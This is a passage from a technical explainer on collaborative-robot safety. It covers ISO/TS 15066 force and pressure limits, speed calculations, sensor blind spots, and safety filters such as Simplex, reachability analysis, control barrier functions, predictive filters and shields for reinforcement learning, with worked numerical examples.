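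The pressure measurements disagree too. Park and colleagues tested 90 Korean men at 15 places on the body and found average thresholds from 65 N/cm² over a nerve in the arm to 196 N/cm² on the back of the hand. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz method with 11 people. Their thresholds were fairly close to the Korean ones, but the Mainz figures were almost three times as high on average. For the abdomen, Mainz reported 335 N/cm², while Behrens and colleagues found 49 N/cm². They also found that the Mainz pressure for the abdomen didn't fit the force of 36 N that the Mainz researchers had measured there. Eleven people is a small sample, but the mismatch between pressure and force is a good reason to suspect that some of the Mainz figures are too high.

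*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that people began to feel pain below the specification's limits but reached the most pain they could bear above them. Very few of the subjects who reached that maximum had even minor bruises. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* tested impacts on 37 people and found that limits vary considerably between studies because researchers use different contact surfaces and conditions.

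The official limits therefore seem too high to prevent pain, but they probably do prevent most injuries. Behrens and colleagues cite early studies in which bruising or swelling began at about three times the force that first caused pain. By that rough measure, a blow to the chest would start to injure people at around 330 N, a little above the official limit of 280 N.

### Turning a force limit into a speed limit

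A programmer can't directly set the force of a collision, but can set the arm's speed. The specification links the two by treating the body part as a spring. In a collision, the energy of the movement compresses the spring until the robot and the body part are moving together:

½ μv² = F² ÷ 2k, which gives v = F ÷ √(μk)

- v is the speed of the robot relative to the person.
- F is the highest force allowed.
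- k is the stiffness of the body part.
- μ is the reduced mass, which combines the mass of the robot, m_r, and that of the body part, m_h: μ = 1 ÷ (1/m_r + 1/m_h). It is always smaller than the lighter of the two.

The specification estimates the robot's mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load counts as 15 kg. For the chest, the specification gives a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m).

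- Reduced mass: 1 ÷ (1/15 + 1/40) = 10.9 kg.
- √(10.9 × 25,000) = 522.
- Speed limit: 280 ÷ 522 = 0.54 m/s.

At this speed, the chest compresses by about 11 mm. If the example robot had the same mass and hit someone at its normal 1.5 m/s, the force would be about 780 N, nearly three times the limit. With the 110 N force limit that Behrens and colleagues propose, the speed limit would drop to 0.21 m/s, below the 0.25 m/s cap for teaching a robot by hand.

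The reduced mass also explains the DLR result for heavy robots. For a 4.5 kg head, raising the robot's mass from 15 kg to a tonne increases the force by only about 14%. (The specification doesn't allow a moving robot to strike the head at all, so this comparison doesn't give a permitted speed.)

Because v is a relative speed, it includes the person's movement. If someone leans towards the arm at 0.3 m/s, the arm may move at no more than 0.24 m/s to stay within the 280 N limit. If a person walks into a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s, the force is well above the limit whatever the robot's settings.

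The limit on pressure can be stricter than the limit on force. Svarny and colleagues assumed that their robot arm might touch a person's chest over an area of only 1 cm². The specification's limit of 240 N/cm² for a brief impact would then allow a force of 240 N, and they calculated a top speed of 0.50 m/s. They ran the arm at 0.42 m/s to leave a margin.

These calculations assume that the person can recoil, but a hand resting on a table can't. The specification, ISO/TS 15066, contradicts itself about such cases. It first defines "quasi-static" contact, which has stricter limits, as contact in which the body part can't move away, but later adds that the pressure has to last for some time. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when a robot arm hits a trapped hand and immediately backs off. That contact is brief, but the hand can't move away, so it doesn't properly fit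 the definition of either type.

If engineers treat the hand as free, with a mass of 0.6 kg, the formula gives speed limits of 1.25 to 1.29 m/s for the four commercial arms in the study. If they treat it as fixed, the limits fall to between 0.28 and 0.40 m/s. Kirschner and colleagues didn't test the higher speeds because they expected the force to exceed their measuring device's 500 N limit.

Even at the lower speeds, all four arms exceeded the 280 N limit for the hand when they struck the device near the centre of their working area, with forces from 289 to 427 N. For a person's back, by contrast, the formula usually predicted much more force than the device measured, which would slow a robot down unnecessarily. Kirschner and colleagues concluded that engineers should measure the force on a trapped body part rather than rely on the formula.

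Measuring the right speed for one point on the robot's path and one part of the human body took almost 0.9 hours. With three points and two body parts, that comes to more than five hours, and somebody has to repeat the measurements whenever the cell changes. This makes it harder for a factory to move collaborative robots quickly to a new job, which is one of their main attractions.

### Sharp tools, blind spots and needless stops

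A robot arm that moves gently is still dangerous if it holds a knife. The pain limits apply only to blunt and moderately hard-edged contacts, and under the specification, designers are to avoid sharp ones altogether. Haddadin and colleagues tested sharp tools by mounting knives, scissors and a screwdriver on a light arm and driving them into pig tissue. Without collision detection, some tools went deep enough to cause a potentially fatal wound. Detection made the cuts much shallower, but it works by sensing resistance, and skin and soft tissue offer little resistance to a sharp blade.

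The part a robot holds can be as dangerous as its tool. Two companies told Sanneman and colleagues that engineers have to judge the safety of the whole system, and many of the parts robots handle have sharp edges. ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot" from its 2025 standard for the same reason. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the standard now treats collaboration as a property of the application, not of the arm.

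Speed and separation monitoring avoids contact, so it can work with sharp tools, but only if the sensors detect everyone. In the NIST system, one person could hide another from the scanners. The software could work out which areas were hidden, but the team hadn't yet connected that information to the function that stopped the robot. The system also recorded where fixed objects stood, such as the legs of a conveyor, and ignored those places. If someone moved an object without making a new recording, the system could miss a person walking through the object's old position.

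Cameras can have some advantages over scanners. Svarny and colleagues used a depth camera and software that identifies a person's head, arms and other body parts, so the robot could respond differently to an approaching hand than to an approaching face. But neither the camera nor the software had a safety rating, which requires evidence that a device will detect its own faults or fail safely. Safety-rated sensors could usually detect only that something had entered a zone.

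An electrically sensitive skin on the arm avoids some blind spots because it detects people right next to it. According to Sanneman and colleagues, such skins have a range of about 10 to 20 cm. The example robot can stop within 20 cm from a speed of 1 m/s, so the skin would protect someone standing still. If the person walks towards the arm, even at 0.25 m/s, the robot needs 27 cm, which is more than the skin's range. One robot maker said that the skins sometimes detected the arm itself and locked it in place.

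The opposite problem is a robot that stops when nobody is in danger. The basic formula assumes that anyone nearby may walk straight at the robot at full speed, even a worker standing at a bench with their back to the arm or someone who is leaving. In the NIST test, the robot stayed still until the mannequin had moved far enough away. Many systems also can't distinguish a person from a cart delivering parts, so they slow down for both. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* proposes distinguishing the two.

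However, engineers can't replace worst-case figures with typical ones. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that the delay in the formula has to cover the longest time the software might take and allow for faulty hardware. A vision system that usually responds in 0.1 s but occasionally needs 0.5 s has to count as a 0.5 s system. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the extra 0.4 s adds 64 cm to the separation distance, plus whatever distance the robot covers in that time. Better software can still remove some needless stops, and safety filters can replace the fixed distance altogether.

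### How factories use collaborative robots

Collaborative robots grew from less than 3% of new industrial robots in 2017 to a little over 10% in 2023, when companies installed about 57,000 of them, according to the International Federation of Robotics. These figures are based on the type of robot, so they don't show how many robots work near people. A company may keep a collaborative robot behind a fence, or use a conventional one with a laser scanner near people every day.

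There is less evidence on actual use, and it comes mostly from interviews. Sanneman and colleagues toured a factory or research site after seven of their nine interviews and saw few collaborative systems. In those, the robot slowed down or stopped while a worker collected finished parts. A manufacturer of power tools and appliances told them that "collaborative robotics is slow-motion robotics" and that a cage can be useful because it keeps people from interrupting the robot. The company still saw some jobs in which a robot could help a worker, and a carmaker said there were many.

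Gleirscher and colleagues likewise report that people and robots mostly take turns in a shared space and rarely work together on the same part. Many manufacturers felt that ISO's guidance didn't go far enough and found too few examples of good practice to copy. Some resorted to barriers or had people and robots work at different times. Neither source gives the number of robots working in each way, and both date from 2020, so they can't show how much has changed since.

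Some factories also favour conventional arms because of cost. According to *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario*, collaborative robots can cost 50% to more than 100% more than ordinary ones, and they are slower and less precise. That seems to conflict with the account of the robot maker who credited collaborative robots' success to low cost. One explanation is that setting up and programming a robot costs far more than the robot itself, as companies told Sanneman and colleagues, so a more expensive arm can cost less overall if it is easy to install. For a factory that already owns a fast conventional arm, adding sensors may make more sense.

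Combining limits on distance with limits on speed and force may be the most productive arrangement. Svarny and colleagues had a robot arm repeatedly pick up and put down objects while a person reached in to replace one. They compared several rules, some of which stopped the robot whenever the person came too close. The arm finished fastest under a rule that let it run at 1 m/s when nobody was near, slowed it to 0.42 m/s when a person approached, and stopped it only if the person's head came within 60 cm. It could keep working beside the person's hands because the formula for safe contact allowed it to bump into them at the lower speed.

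## Safety filters: checking each command before the robot moves

The ISO separation rule assumes the worst case, in which a person and a robot head straight for each other. A safety filter instead checks the command the robot is about to carry out, so an arm moving away from a person can keep its speed, while one moving towards a person has to slow down in time.

### The main controller proposes, the filter checks

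*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes the basic design that most safety filters share. The main controller proposes a command, such as a speed for each joint. A monitor predicts whether the command would take the robot out of the safe set. If it would, the filter alters the command or replaces it with a safe one. The filter repeats this process every control cycle, which in recent tests was 50 to 500 times a second.

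The **safe set** is the set of states from which the robot can still avoid every forbidden outcome. A state includes speeds as well as positions, so a robot can be outside the safe set before anything has gone wrong. The example robot, moving at 1.5 m/s, needs 0.225 m to brake. If its arm is 0.2 m from a steel post and moving towards it, the arm hasn't touched the post yet, but no command can prevent the collision. (This leaves out the controller's 0.1 s delay, as do the calculations below unless they mention it.)

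A set of states is **forward invariant** if a system that starts inside the set always stays inside it. From any state in the safe set, the robot has at least one way to remain safe. A filter makes this set forward invariant by passing a command only if the robot will still be in the set in the next cycle. The robot therefore always has a safe option, however bad the proposed commands are.

This argument doesn't depend on where the commands come from. The main controller can be a program full of bugs, a neural network or a person with a joystick. Engineers can also design the filter without knowing what job the robot will do.

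It is hard to find a safe set that lets a robot do useful work. A robot that stands still without touching anything is in a safe set and can stay there by never moving, but then it gets nothing done. Hsu and colleagues describe early self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Ideally, a filter would use the largest possible safe set, so that it interfered only when it had to. For most robots, that set is too hard to compute, so engineers have found several ways to work with smaller ones.

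### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

One method came from factories where people were afraid to update their software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found a way to improve a plant's yield and product quality. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had brought down the whole process and cost thousands of dollars.

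Backup computers didn't solve this problem. Plants often ran the same program on several computers and used the majority's output, but every copy had the same bugs. If engineers upgraded one computer out of three, the other two outvoted it. If they upgraded two and the new version had a bug, the system used the faulty output.

The Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, runs a new controller alongside a simple one that engineers already trust. The simple one, the **fallback controller**, takes over when the new one is about to do something unsafe. The team demonstrated this by having a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless something keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control program while it was running and add any bugs they liked. According to the team, these changes could improve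 the balancing but not make it worse.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove that a fast one is. They can still use the fast one, because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead.

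A robot's commands are harder to check than a sorted list because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. But software can often predict whether the fallback controller could still recover after the robot carries out the command. Simplex rejects a command if recovery would be in doubt and passes it otherwise, even if it is clumsy or wasteful. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

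Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The backup controller uses control rules from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the plane within the range of conditions that the backup can handle.

A robot arm bolted to the floor has an easier fallback than an aeroplane because it can brake and stand still. Suppose the example robot is 0.30 m from a post, its main controller keeps commanding 1.5 m/s, and the filter checks every 0.02 s. At that speed, the arm moves 3 cm between checks.

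- At 0.30 m, the command would leave 0.27 m. The arm needs 0.225 m to brake, so the filter passes the command.
- At 0.27 m, the command would leave 0.24 m, which is still enough.
- At 0.24 m, the command would leave only 0.21 m. The filter rejects it and the arm brakes, stopping 1.5 cm from the post.

This works only if a fault in the main controller can't affect the simpler fallback controller. Sha lists three conditions: the main controller's complex software must not be able to corrupt the fallback, the fallback must always run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have listed. One way to protect the fallback is to put it on a separate chip, so that an operating system crash can't affect it.

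A weak fallback makes the filter more restrictive, because the robot has to stay in states from which that fallback can keep it safe. A filter that simply switches between two controllers can also cause jerky movement. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues show both problems in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, using a simulated inverted pendulum. For six seconds, the proposed commands alternated between full torque in opposite directions. The filter kept the pendulum within its limits, but let it use only a small part of the permitted range of angles and speeds. Near the edge of the safe set, the torque jumped rapidly back and forth as the filter switched between the two controllers.

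### Reachability: working back from a collision

Reachability analysis can find the largest safe set. It starts with the collision states and works backwards to find every state from which the robot can no longer avoid a collision. The remaining states make up the safe set.

The mathematics comes from Rufus Isaacs of the RAND Corporation, who analysed games in which one player chases another in the 1950s and 60s. In the robot version, the controller tries to avoid a collision and treats anything uncertain, such as a gust of wind or a person's next step, as an opponent trying to cause one. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) gave an algorithm for computing the outcome of such games. It can handle nonlinear systems, in which effects aren't proportional to their causes, and uncertain parameters such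 as the weight of a load.

The computer usually divides all possible states into a grid and gives each state x a value V(x). This is the smallest margin that the robot will ever have if it makes the best possible moves and its opponent makes the worst. The computer works backwards in small time steps:

V_now(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over w of V_next(f(x, u, w)) }

- g(x) is the margin in the present state, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. It is negative in a collision.
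- u is the robot's command.
- w is the disturbance, which is the opponent's move.
- f(x, u, w) is the state one time step later.

The inner part of the formula finds the command whose worst-case outcome is best. Taking the smaller of that result and g(x) ensures that a collision now counts even if all later states are safe. The computer repeats this step until the values stop changing. The states where V is zero or more form the largest safe set, and the calculation also gives the best escape command for each state. A filter can then allow any command that keeps V at zero or more and replace all others with the escape command.

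For the example robot and a fixed post, the state has only two variables, distance and speed, and the answer is the braking distance. At 1.5 m/s, the arm is safe if it is at least 22.5 cm from the post. If worn brakes might slow the arm at anywhere from 4 to 5 m/s², the opponent always picks 4, the weakest braking, and the distance needed at 1.5 m/s grows to 28 cm.

The drawback is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, the two-variable problem has 10,000 states. An arm with six joints has at least 12 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so its grid would have 10²⁴ states, far more than any computer can store. Adding a person makes the grid larger still. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) says that this growth makes the method intractable to use directly in most cases, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical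 limit at about six variables.

Researchers have tried splitting a system into smaller parts, building special hardware and training neural networks to estimate V. A neural network can handle many more variables, but a filter that relies on its estimates is not guaranteed to keep the robot safe, because the network may be wrong about a state that nobody tested.

### Control barrier functions: limiting how fast the margin shrinks

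A control barrier function lets a filter correct commands gradually instead of only at the last moment. Hsu and colleagues credit Wieland and colleagues with first developing the idea and Ames and colleagues with refining it. In 2014, Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada applied it to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front.

Engineers choose a function h that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge, so h measures how much margin is left. The filter then enforces

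dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is how fast h is changing and γ is a positive number that the engineers choose. The less margin there is, the more slowly it may shrink. With γ = 2 per second, a margin of 0.3 m may shrink by at most 0.6 m per second, and a margin of 0.03 m by at most 0.06 m per second. At h = 0 the margin may not shrink at all, so the robot can't leave the safe set.

Many commands may satisfy this rule, so the filter picks the one closest to the main controller's proposal by minimising the squared difference between the two. For many robots, this minimisation is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that a computer can solve in about a millisecond. If the proposed command already satisfies the rule, the filter passes it unchanged.

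For the example robot and a fixed post, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2a)

where d is the distance to the post, v is the arm's speed towards it and a is the hardest that the arm can brake, 5 m/s². So h is the distance that would be left over if the arm braked fully from now on. Suppose the arm is 0.5 m away and moving at 1.5 m/s.

- The margin is h = 0.5 − 0.225 = 0.275 m.
- If the arm brakes at a rate b, the distance to the post shrinks by v each second, while the braking distance shrinks by vb/a. So dh/dt = −v + vb/a = −v(1 − b/a).
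- With γ = 2, the rule is −v(1 − b/a) ≥ −2h, which rearranges to b ≥ a(1 − 2h/v).
- Putting in the numbers gives b ≥ 5 × (1 − 0.55/1.5) = 3.2 m/s².

The filter therefore requires braking of at least 3.2 m/s², which is within the arm's limits. If the main controller already commands braking at 4 m/s², the filter changes nothing. If the main controller commands the arm to continue at full speed, the filter makes the arm brake at 3.2 m/s².

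For two values of γ, the table shows the least braking the filter would accept at other distances if the arm were still moving at 1.5 m/s.

| Distance to post | Margin h | Least braking, γ = 2 | Least braking, γ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m | 0.775 m | None | None |
| 0.8 m | 0.575 m | 1.2 m/s² | None |
| 0.5 m | 0.275 m | 3.2 m/s² | None |
| 0.3 m | 0.075 m | 4.5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 0.225 m | 0 | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

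At the edge of the safe set, the filter requires exactly full braking whatever the value of γ. γ determines how early the filter starts to slow the arm. With γ = 2, it starts just under a metre from the post, and an arm that is still being commanded forward slows to a little over 0.2 m/s by the time it is 10 cm away. With γ = 10, the arm can keep its full speed until it is 37.5 cm away, but then has to brake more suddenly.

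A real filter must also allow for the controller's delay, which uses up another 15 cm and leaves a margin of only 12.5 cm at half a metre.

The hard part is finding h. It was easy here because the arm moved in a straight line towards something that stood still. A real arm has several joints, each with its own limits, and people move. For any choice of h, the motors must always be able to satisfy the rule, right up to the edge of the safe set. With h = d, for example, the rule would limit an arm half a metre from the post to 1 m/s. An arm already moving at 1.5 m/s can't slow down instantly, so no command available to it would satisfy the rule.

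Hsu and colleagues report that methods for constructing barrier functions tend to work only for certain kinds of system and are hard to apply to complex robots. Reachability analysis can provide a barrier function, because its value function V can serve as h wherever V is smooth. But computing V again requires an enormous grid of states.

### Predictive filters: planning the stop in advance

A predictive safety filter checks each command by simulation, so it doesn't need to find the whole safe set beforehand. In each cycle, it simulates one step of the proposed command, followed by a fallback plan that ends in a state known to be safe, usually a standstill. If the simulated robot gets there without hitting anything, the filter passes the command. Otherwise, the robot follows the fallback plan that the filter checked in the previous cycle. The three-cycle example with the post used a very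 simple predictive filter. More advanced versions search for a new fallback plan in every cycle, so they interfere less but need more computing power.

Predictive filters can work in places that a robot hasn't mapped. A mobile robot can treat all unseen space as blocked and accept only commands that let it stop within the space it has seen. It then slows down before a blind corner without a special rule for corners. Hsu and colleagues prove that such a robot won't hit anything as long as its surroundings don't move, so the proof doesn't cover a person who steps out from behind the corner.

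A safety filter that accounts for people has to simulate many possible futures. After 0.4 s, someone who can walk at 1.6 m/s in any direction may be anywhere within 0.64 m of where they started, and the robot's plan has to avoid that whole area. In a crowded room, these areas soon overlap and the robot can't move, which researchers call the freezing robot problem. One remedy is to ignore very unlikely movements and accept a small chance of failure. Hsu and colleagues consider this reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, but not for self-driving cars, where rare events can cause the worst accidents.

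(Some filters use logical rules over a list of possible actions, and others learn from camera images what to avoid.)

### What a proof covers

A proof about a safety filter shows that a robot will never enter a forbidden state as long as certain assumptions hold. Hsu and colleagues reject the common objection that such proofs promise "absolute safety". They compare the assumptions to the operating conditions that engineers define for a self-driving car, such as particular roads, weather and times of day.

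One assumption is that the robot can brake as hard as its specification says. Suppose a filter lets the example robot approach a post at 1.5 m/s and applies full braking at the edge of the safe set, 22.5 cm away. If wear has reduced the robot's maximum deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s², the arm hits the post at about 0.67 m/s. The filter has worked as designed, but its safety proof is valid only for a robot that can brake at 5 m/s².

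The proof also assumes accurate sensing. If the brakes work but the post is 5 cm closer than the sensor reports, the arm hits it at about 0.71 m/s. The software in the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco made a much larger sensing error when it recorded the collision as a minor side impact. A filter that relied on the same record would probably have let the car pull over.

Engineers can allow for known errors by making the filter require more distance for stopping. If the example filter assumes braking of 4 m/s² and subtracts 5 cm from every measured distance, the margin it calculates at half a metre falls from 0.275 m to about 0.17 m. The robot slows down earlier, but it stays safe when both faults occur at once.

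A larger margin doesn't help with something missing from the model. If the gripper picks up a metre-long pipe and the model still ends at the gripper, the filter can overestimate the distance to an obstacle by up to a metre. The list of hazards can also be incomplete. A filter that only checks for collisions will let the robot drop a heavy part on someone's foot, because opening the gripper doesn't move the arm closer to anything.

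### An arm that calculates its own separation distance

Recent tests have examined these assumptions on physical robots. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), Parma, Tonola and colleagues built ISO's separation rule into the controller of a UR10e, a collaborative arm that they hung from a ceiling. A stereo camera tracked 18 points on a person's body, and a second sensor with radar checked the person's position.

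The usual form of the rule assumes a fixed walking speed, which was 1.6 m/s in this experiment. With the other settings used (a reaction time of 0.15 s, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a minimum distance of 25 cm), an arm may approach a person at 1 m/s only if they are at least 1.48 m apart. Parma and colleagues replaced the fixed walking speed with the person's measured speed and acceleration. Their function h is the smallest distance there would be between the person and the robot during an emergency stop, minus the 25 cm. If the person is walking away, h stays large and the arm can keep working.

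They compared three controllers in simulation, using the same recording of a person's movements and the same pick-and-place job:

| Controller | Laps completed in 15,000 s | Planned points reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual rule, which only slows the arm | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function, arm free to swerve | 994 | 63% |
| Barrier function, arm slows and swerves only slightly | 789 | 93% |

With the usual rule, the arm took about six minutes per lap because it kept stopping. The arm that was free to swerve was the fastest, but it missed more than a third of its planned points and swung into the person's workspace. Limiting how far it could swerve reduced the number of laps by about a fifth and the average deviation from the planned path by 63%. On the real arm, the deviation fell by about half.

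The barrier function accounts for only part of the improvement over the usual rule, because the new controllers also used better information about the person and could leave the planned path, while the usual rule could only slow the arm down. A version of the usual rule that used measured speeds would have been a fairer comparison.

In tests on the real arm, h sometimes became negative while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the person had moved faster than the software predicted and the arm couldn't reverse quickly enough. Parma and colleagues call this state potentially hazardous and suggest a minimum distance of more than 25 cm. Their method guarantees safety only when people move as the model predicts, although they conclude that it "mathematically guarantees safety".

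The computer also has to finish each calculation in time, here within 2 ms. It failed to find a solution in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes at 500 cycles a second, and the arm then repeated its previous command. A single repeated command lasts only 2 ms and probably does no harm, but a filter that people depend on needs a way to handle many failures in a row.

### Allowing contact, but only gentle contact

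*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents a predictive filter that lets a robot arm touch people. In each cycle, the filter plans one step of the intended movement followed by a complete stop. It then calculates all the space the arm could occupy during that time and all the space each part of the person's body could reach at up to 1.6 m/s. If these spaces don't overlap, no contact is possible and the arm carries on.

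If they do overlap, the filter checks how hard the arm could hit and whether it could trap a body part against a table, a wall or another part of the robot. The arm can trap a body part only if the gap is narrower than that body part and the arm is moving towards the surface. For a hand and a tool with a hard edge, the filter allows 0.375 joules of energy if the hand is free and only 0.02 joules if the arm could trap it. The arm carries on if its energy is below the limit. Otherwise it follows the last stopping plan that passed the check.

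The researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated how far a robot arm would get along its path beside them. The results are percentages of the distance that it would cover with no safety system:

- 7% if the arm stopped whenever anyone came within 1.17 m of its base
- 39% if it never moved faster than 0.25 m/s
- 59% if it stopped at the last moment that would still prevent contact
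- 93% with the new filter

In a test with a real Schunk arm and a person working beside it, the new filter reached 93.7%, compared with 55.9% for the last-moment stop. Much of the gain came from distinguishing touches that could trap the person from those that could not. Without that distinction, the filter reached 82% in simulation.

Thumm and colleagues also measured the force when the arm trapped a device that imitates different parts of the body. They tried four tool shapes on five body parts, five times each, and none of the 100 collisions exceeded its limit. But they entered the position of the body part by hand, so these collisions tested the arm's control and not its ability to detect people. For the tasks with real people, they used a motion-tracking system, which most factories don't have. They suggest laser scanners or depth cameras as alternatives, but the proof would then depend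 on knowing the largest error those sensors can make.

The proof also assumes that nobody hurts themselves by moving into the arm, and that no part of the body approaches it faster than 1.6 m/s, although a reaching hand can move faster.

### A humanoid at the electrical switches

Filters can also correct a human operator's commands. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot whose arms copied the movements of a person in a virtual-reality headset. The robot had to operate one of two switches on a wall without touching the other. In a substation, such a robot could spare a worker from standing next to live equipment, but a slightly inaccurate movement could make it hit the wrong switch.

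Before each set of trials, the robot's head camera measured the scene, and the software modelled the walls and switches as boxes. After the operator chose a target, a barrier function kept the robot's tool at least 5 cm from everything except the target. The function ran about 50 cycles a second and let the remaining margin shrink by at most 35% in each cycle. If the tool reached the 5 cm limit and the operator kept pushing towards the wrong switch, the arm withdrew to its starting position and waited for permission to continue.

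The operator made 12 attempts from two standing positions, each time first trying to operate the target and then deliberately moving the tool towards the wrong switch.

- The robot operated the target in 10 of the 12 attempts. In the other two, the operator had just changed targets, and the new one was beyond the arm's reach.
- It never operated the wrong switch.
- It withdrew automatically in 11 attempts. In the remaining one, the arm froze for 61 seconds.
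- The measured distance to the wrong switch fell slightly below the limit, to 49.04 mm, because the arm lagged behind its commands.

Twelve attempts is a small sample. A filter that failed one time in five would still have about a 7% chance of passing all 12. But the result is stronger evidence than 12 ordinary attempts would be, because the operator was trying to make the filter fail.

The long freeze happened when the tool moved past the edge of the box around the wrong switch. The software could no longer calculate a reliable distance, so it held the arm still. Because nothing moved, the calculation kept failing until the operator asked for a manual return. Liu and colleagues count this as a weakness because the filter had no time limit on such a hold. The freeze was harmless because the switches weren't connected to power, but freezing halfway through operating a live switch could be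 dangerous.

The filter can't detect whether the operator has chosen the correct switch. If the operator selects the left-hand switch by mistake, the filter lets the robot operate it and protects the right-hand one. Liu and colleagues therefore leave that check to the operator and the power company's usual procedure, in which the person doing the switching reads the device's nameplate and confirms the sequence.

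They also simulated a different task, in which the robot pressed a button with its finger. The filter had extra rules about which part of the hand could touch the button and in which direction the finger could move. With the filter, all nine runs were safe and successful. Without it, the robot pressed the button every time, but in four of the nine runs it also touched something it shouldn't. Six of the nine runs used inputs that the researchers had designed to cause mistakes, so these results don't show how often an operator would normally make an error.

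In the simulation, the filter normally had a perfect map of the button panel. When the researchers rotated the panel by five degrees and left the map unchanged, the finger missed the button but touched nothing forbidden. A 3 cm error in the map did not change the outcome.

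## Shields for robots that learn

In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner learns a job by trial and error. At each step, it picks an action and gets back a number called a reward, which is high for good results and negative for bad ones. A robot that carries boxes might get 10 points for a delivery and lose 100 for bumping into someone. Over many thousands of tries, the learner finds out which action tends to earn the most in each situation. To do that, it has to try actions whose results it can't predict, and early on it often picks actions at random.

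Learning from penalties is dangerous on a real robot near people, because the learner gets the penalty for a collision only after the collision. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that penalties also don't guarantee safety after training. The learner adds up rewards and penalties, so a gain can outweigh a risk. If a shortcut earns 1 point and a collision loses 100, taking the shortcut raises the average score whenever the chance of a collision is below 1%. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated grid with patches of lava, where a learner reached a reasonable score but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

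Large penalties can also make a robot useless. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, trained a learner to cross a grid that other robots patrolled. It earned 1,000 points for reaching the far corner, lost 1,000 for getting caught, and lost 1 for every step. The learner ended up staying in a corner until time ran out, scoring −100 when the best possible score was 991.

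A **shield** is a safety filter that removes dangerous actions from a robot's choices instead of penalising them. Engineers compute it from logical rules over a list of possible actions, though some researchers call any safety filter a shield.

### From traffic lights to learning robots

The first shields were for computer hardware, which is often too complex for engineers to prove correct. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, proposed leaving the design alone and attaching a small extra circuit that enforces only a few vital rules. One of their examples is a set of traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may be very complicated, with car sensors, pedestrian buttons and timing that depends on the weather, but the shield needs only three rules:

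- The two roads never have a green light at the same time.
- Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle is approaching.
- The green light never passes from one road to the other without both lights being red in between.

Software produced the shield from these rules in a fraction of a second. The researchers then planted two rare bugs in a traffic-light controller. In a test run, the shield corrected both and left every other output alone. Larger sets of rules took longer. For a component that controls access to a computer's data bus, the software needed 0.1 seconds for the simplest rules but ran out of time after an hour on three of the nine combinations of rules.

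In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied the idea of a shield to systems that learn. Such a system is even harder to check than a chip because its behaviour keeps changing. But a shield, like other safety filters, works regardless of what produces the commands.

### How to compute a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. The learner opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to use as little energy as possible.

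1. **Write the rule in temporal logic**, which adds terms such as "always" (G) and "at the next step" (X) to ordinary logic. The tank must never run dry or overflow: G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for three seconds. For closing, that is G((open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close)): if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that.
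2. **Make a coarse model of the surroundings.** Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out. The model leaves out the heater's energy use, which has no bearing on the rule.
3. **Treat the rest of the world as an opponent.** The controller chooses the valve setting, and the opponent chooses the flows, within the model's limits, to try to break the rule. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
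4. **Work backwards from the states that break the rule.** Mark every state from which the opponent can force the game into a marked state whatever the controller does, and repeat until there is nothing new to mark. The unmarked states are the safe set.

The shield allows an action only if it leads to a safe state whatever the opponent does next. Finding these actions takes the same backward reasoning as reachability analysis, but over a list of separate states.

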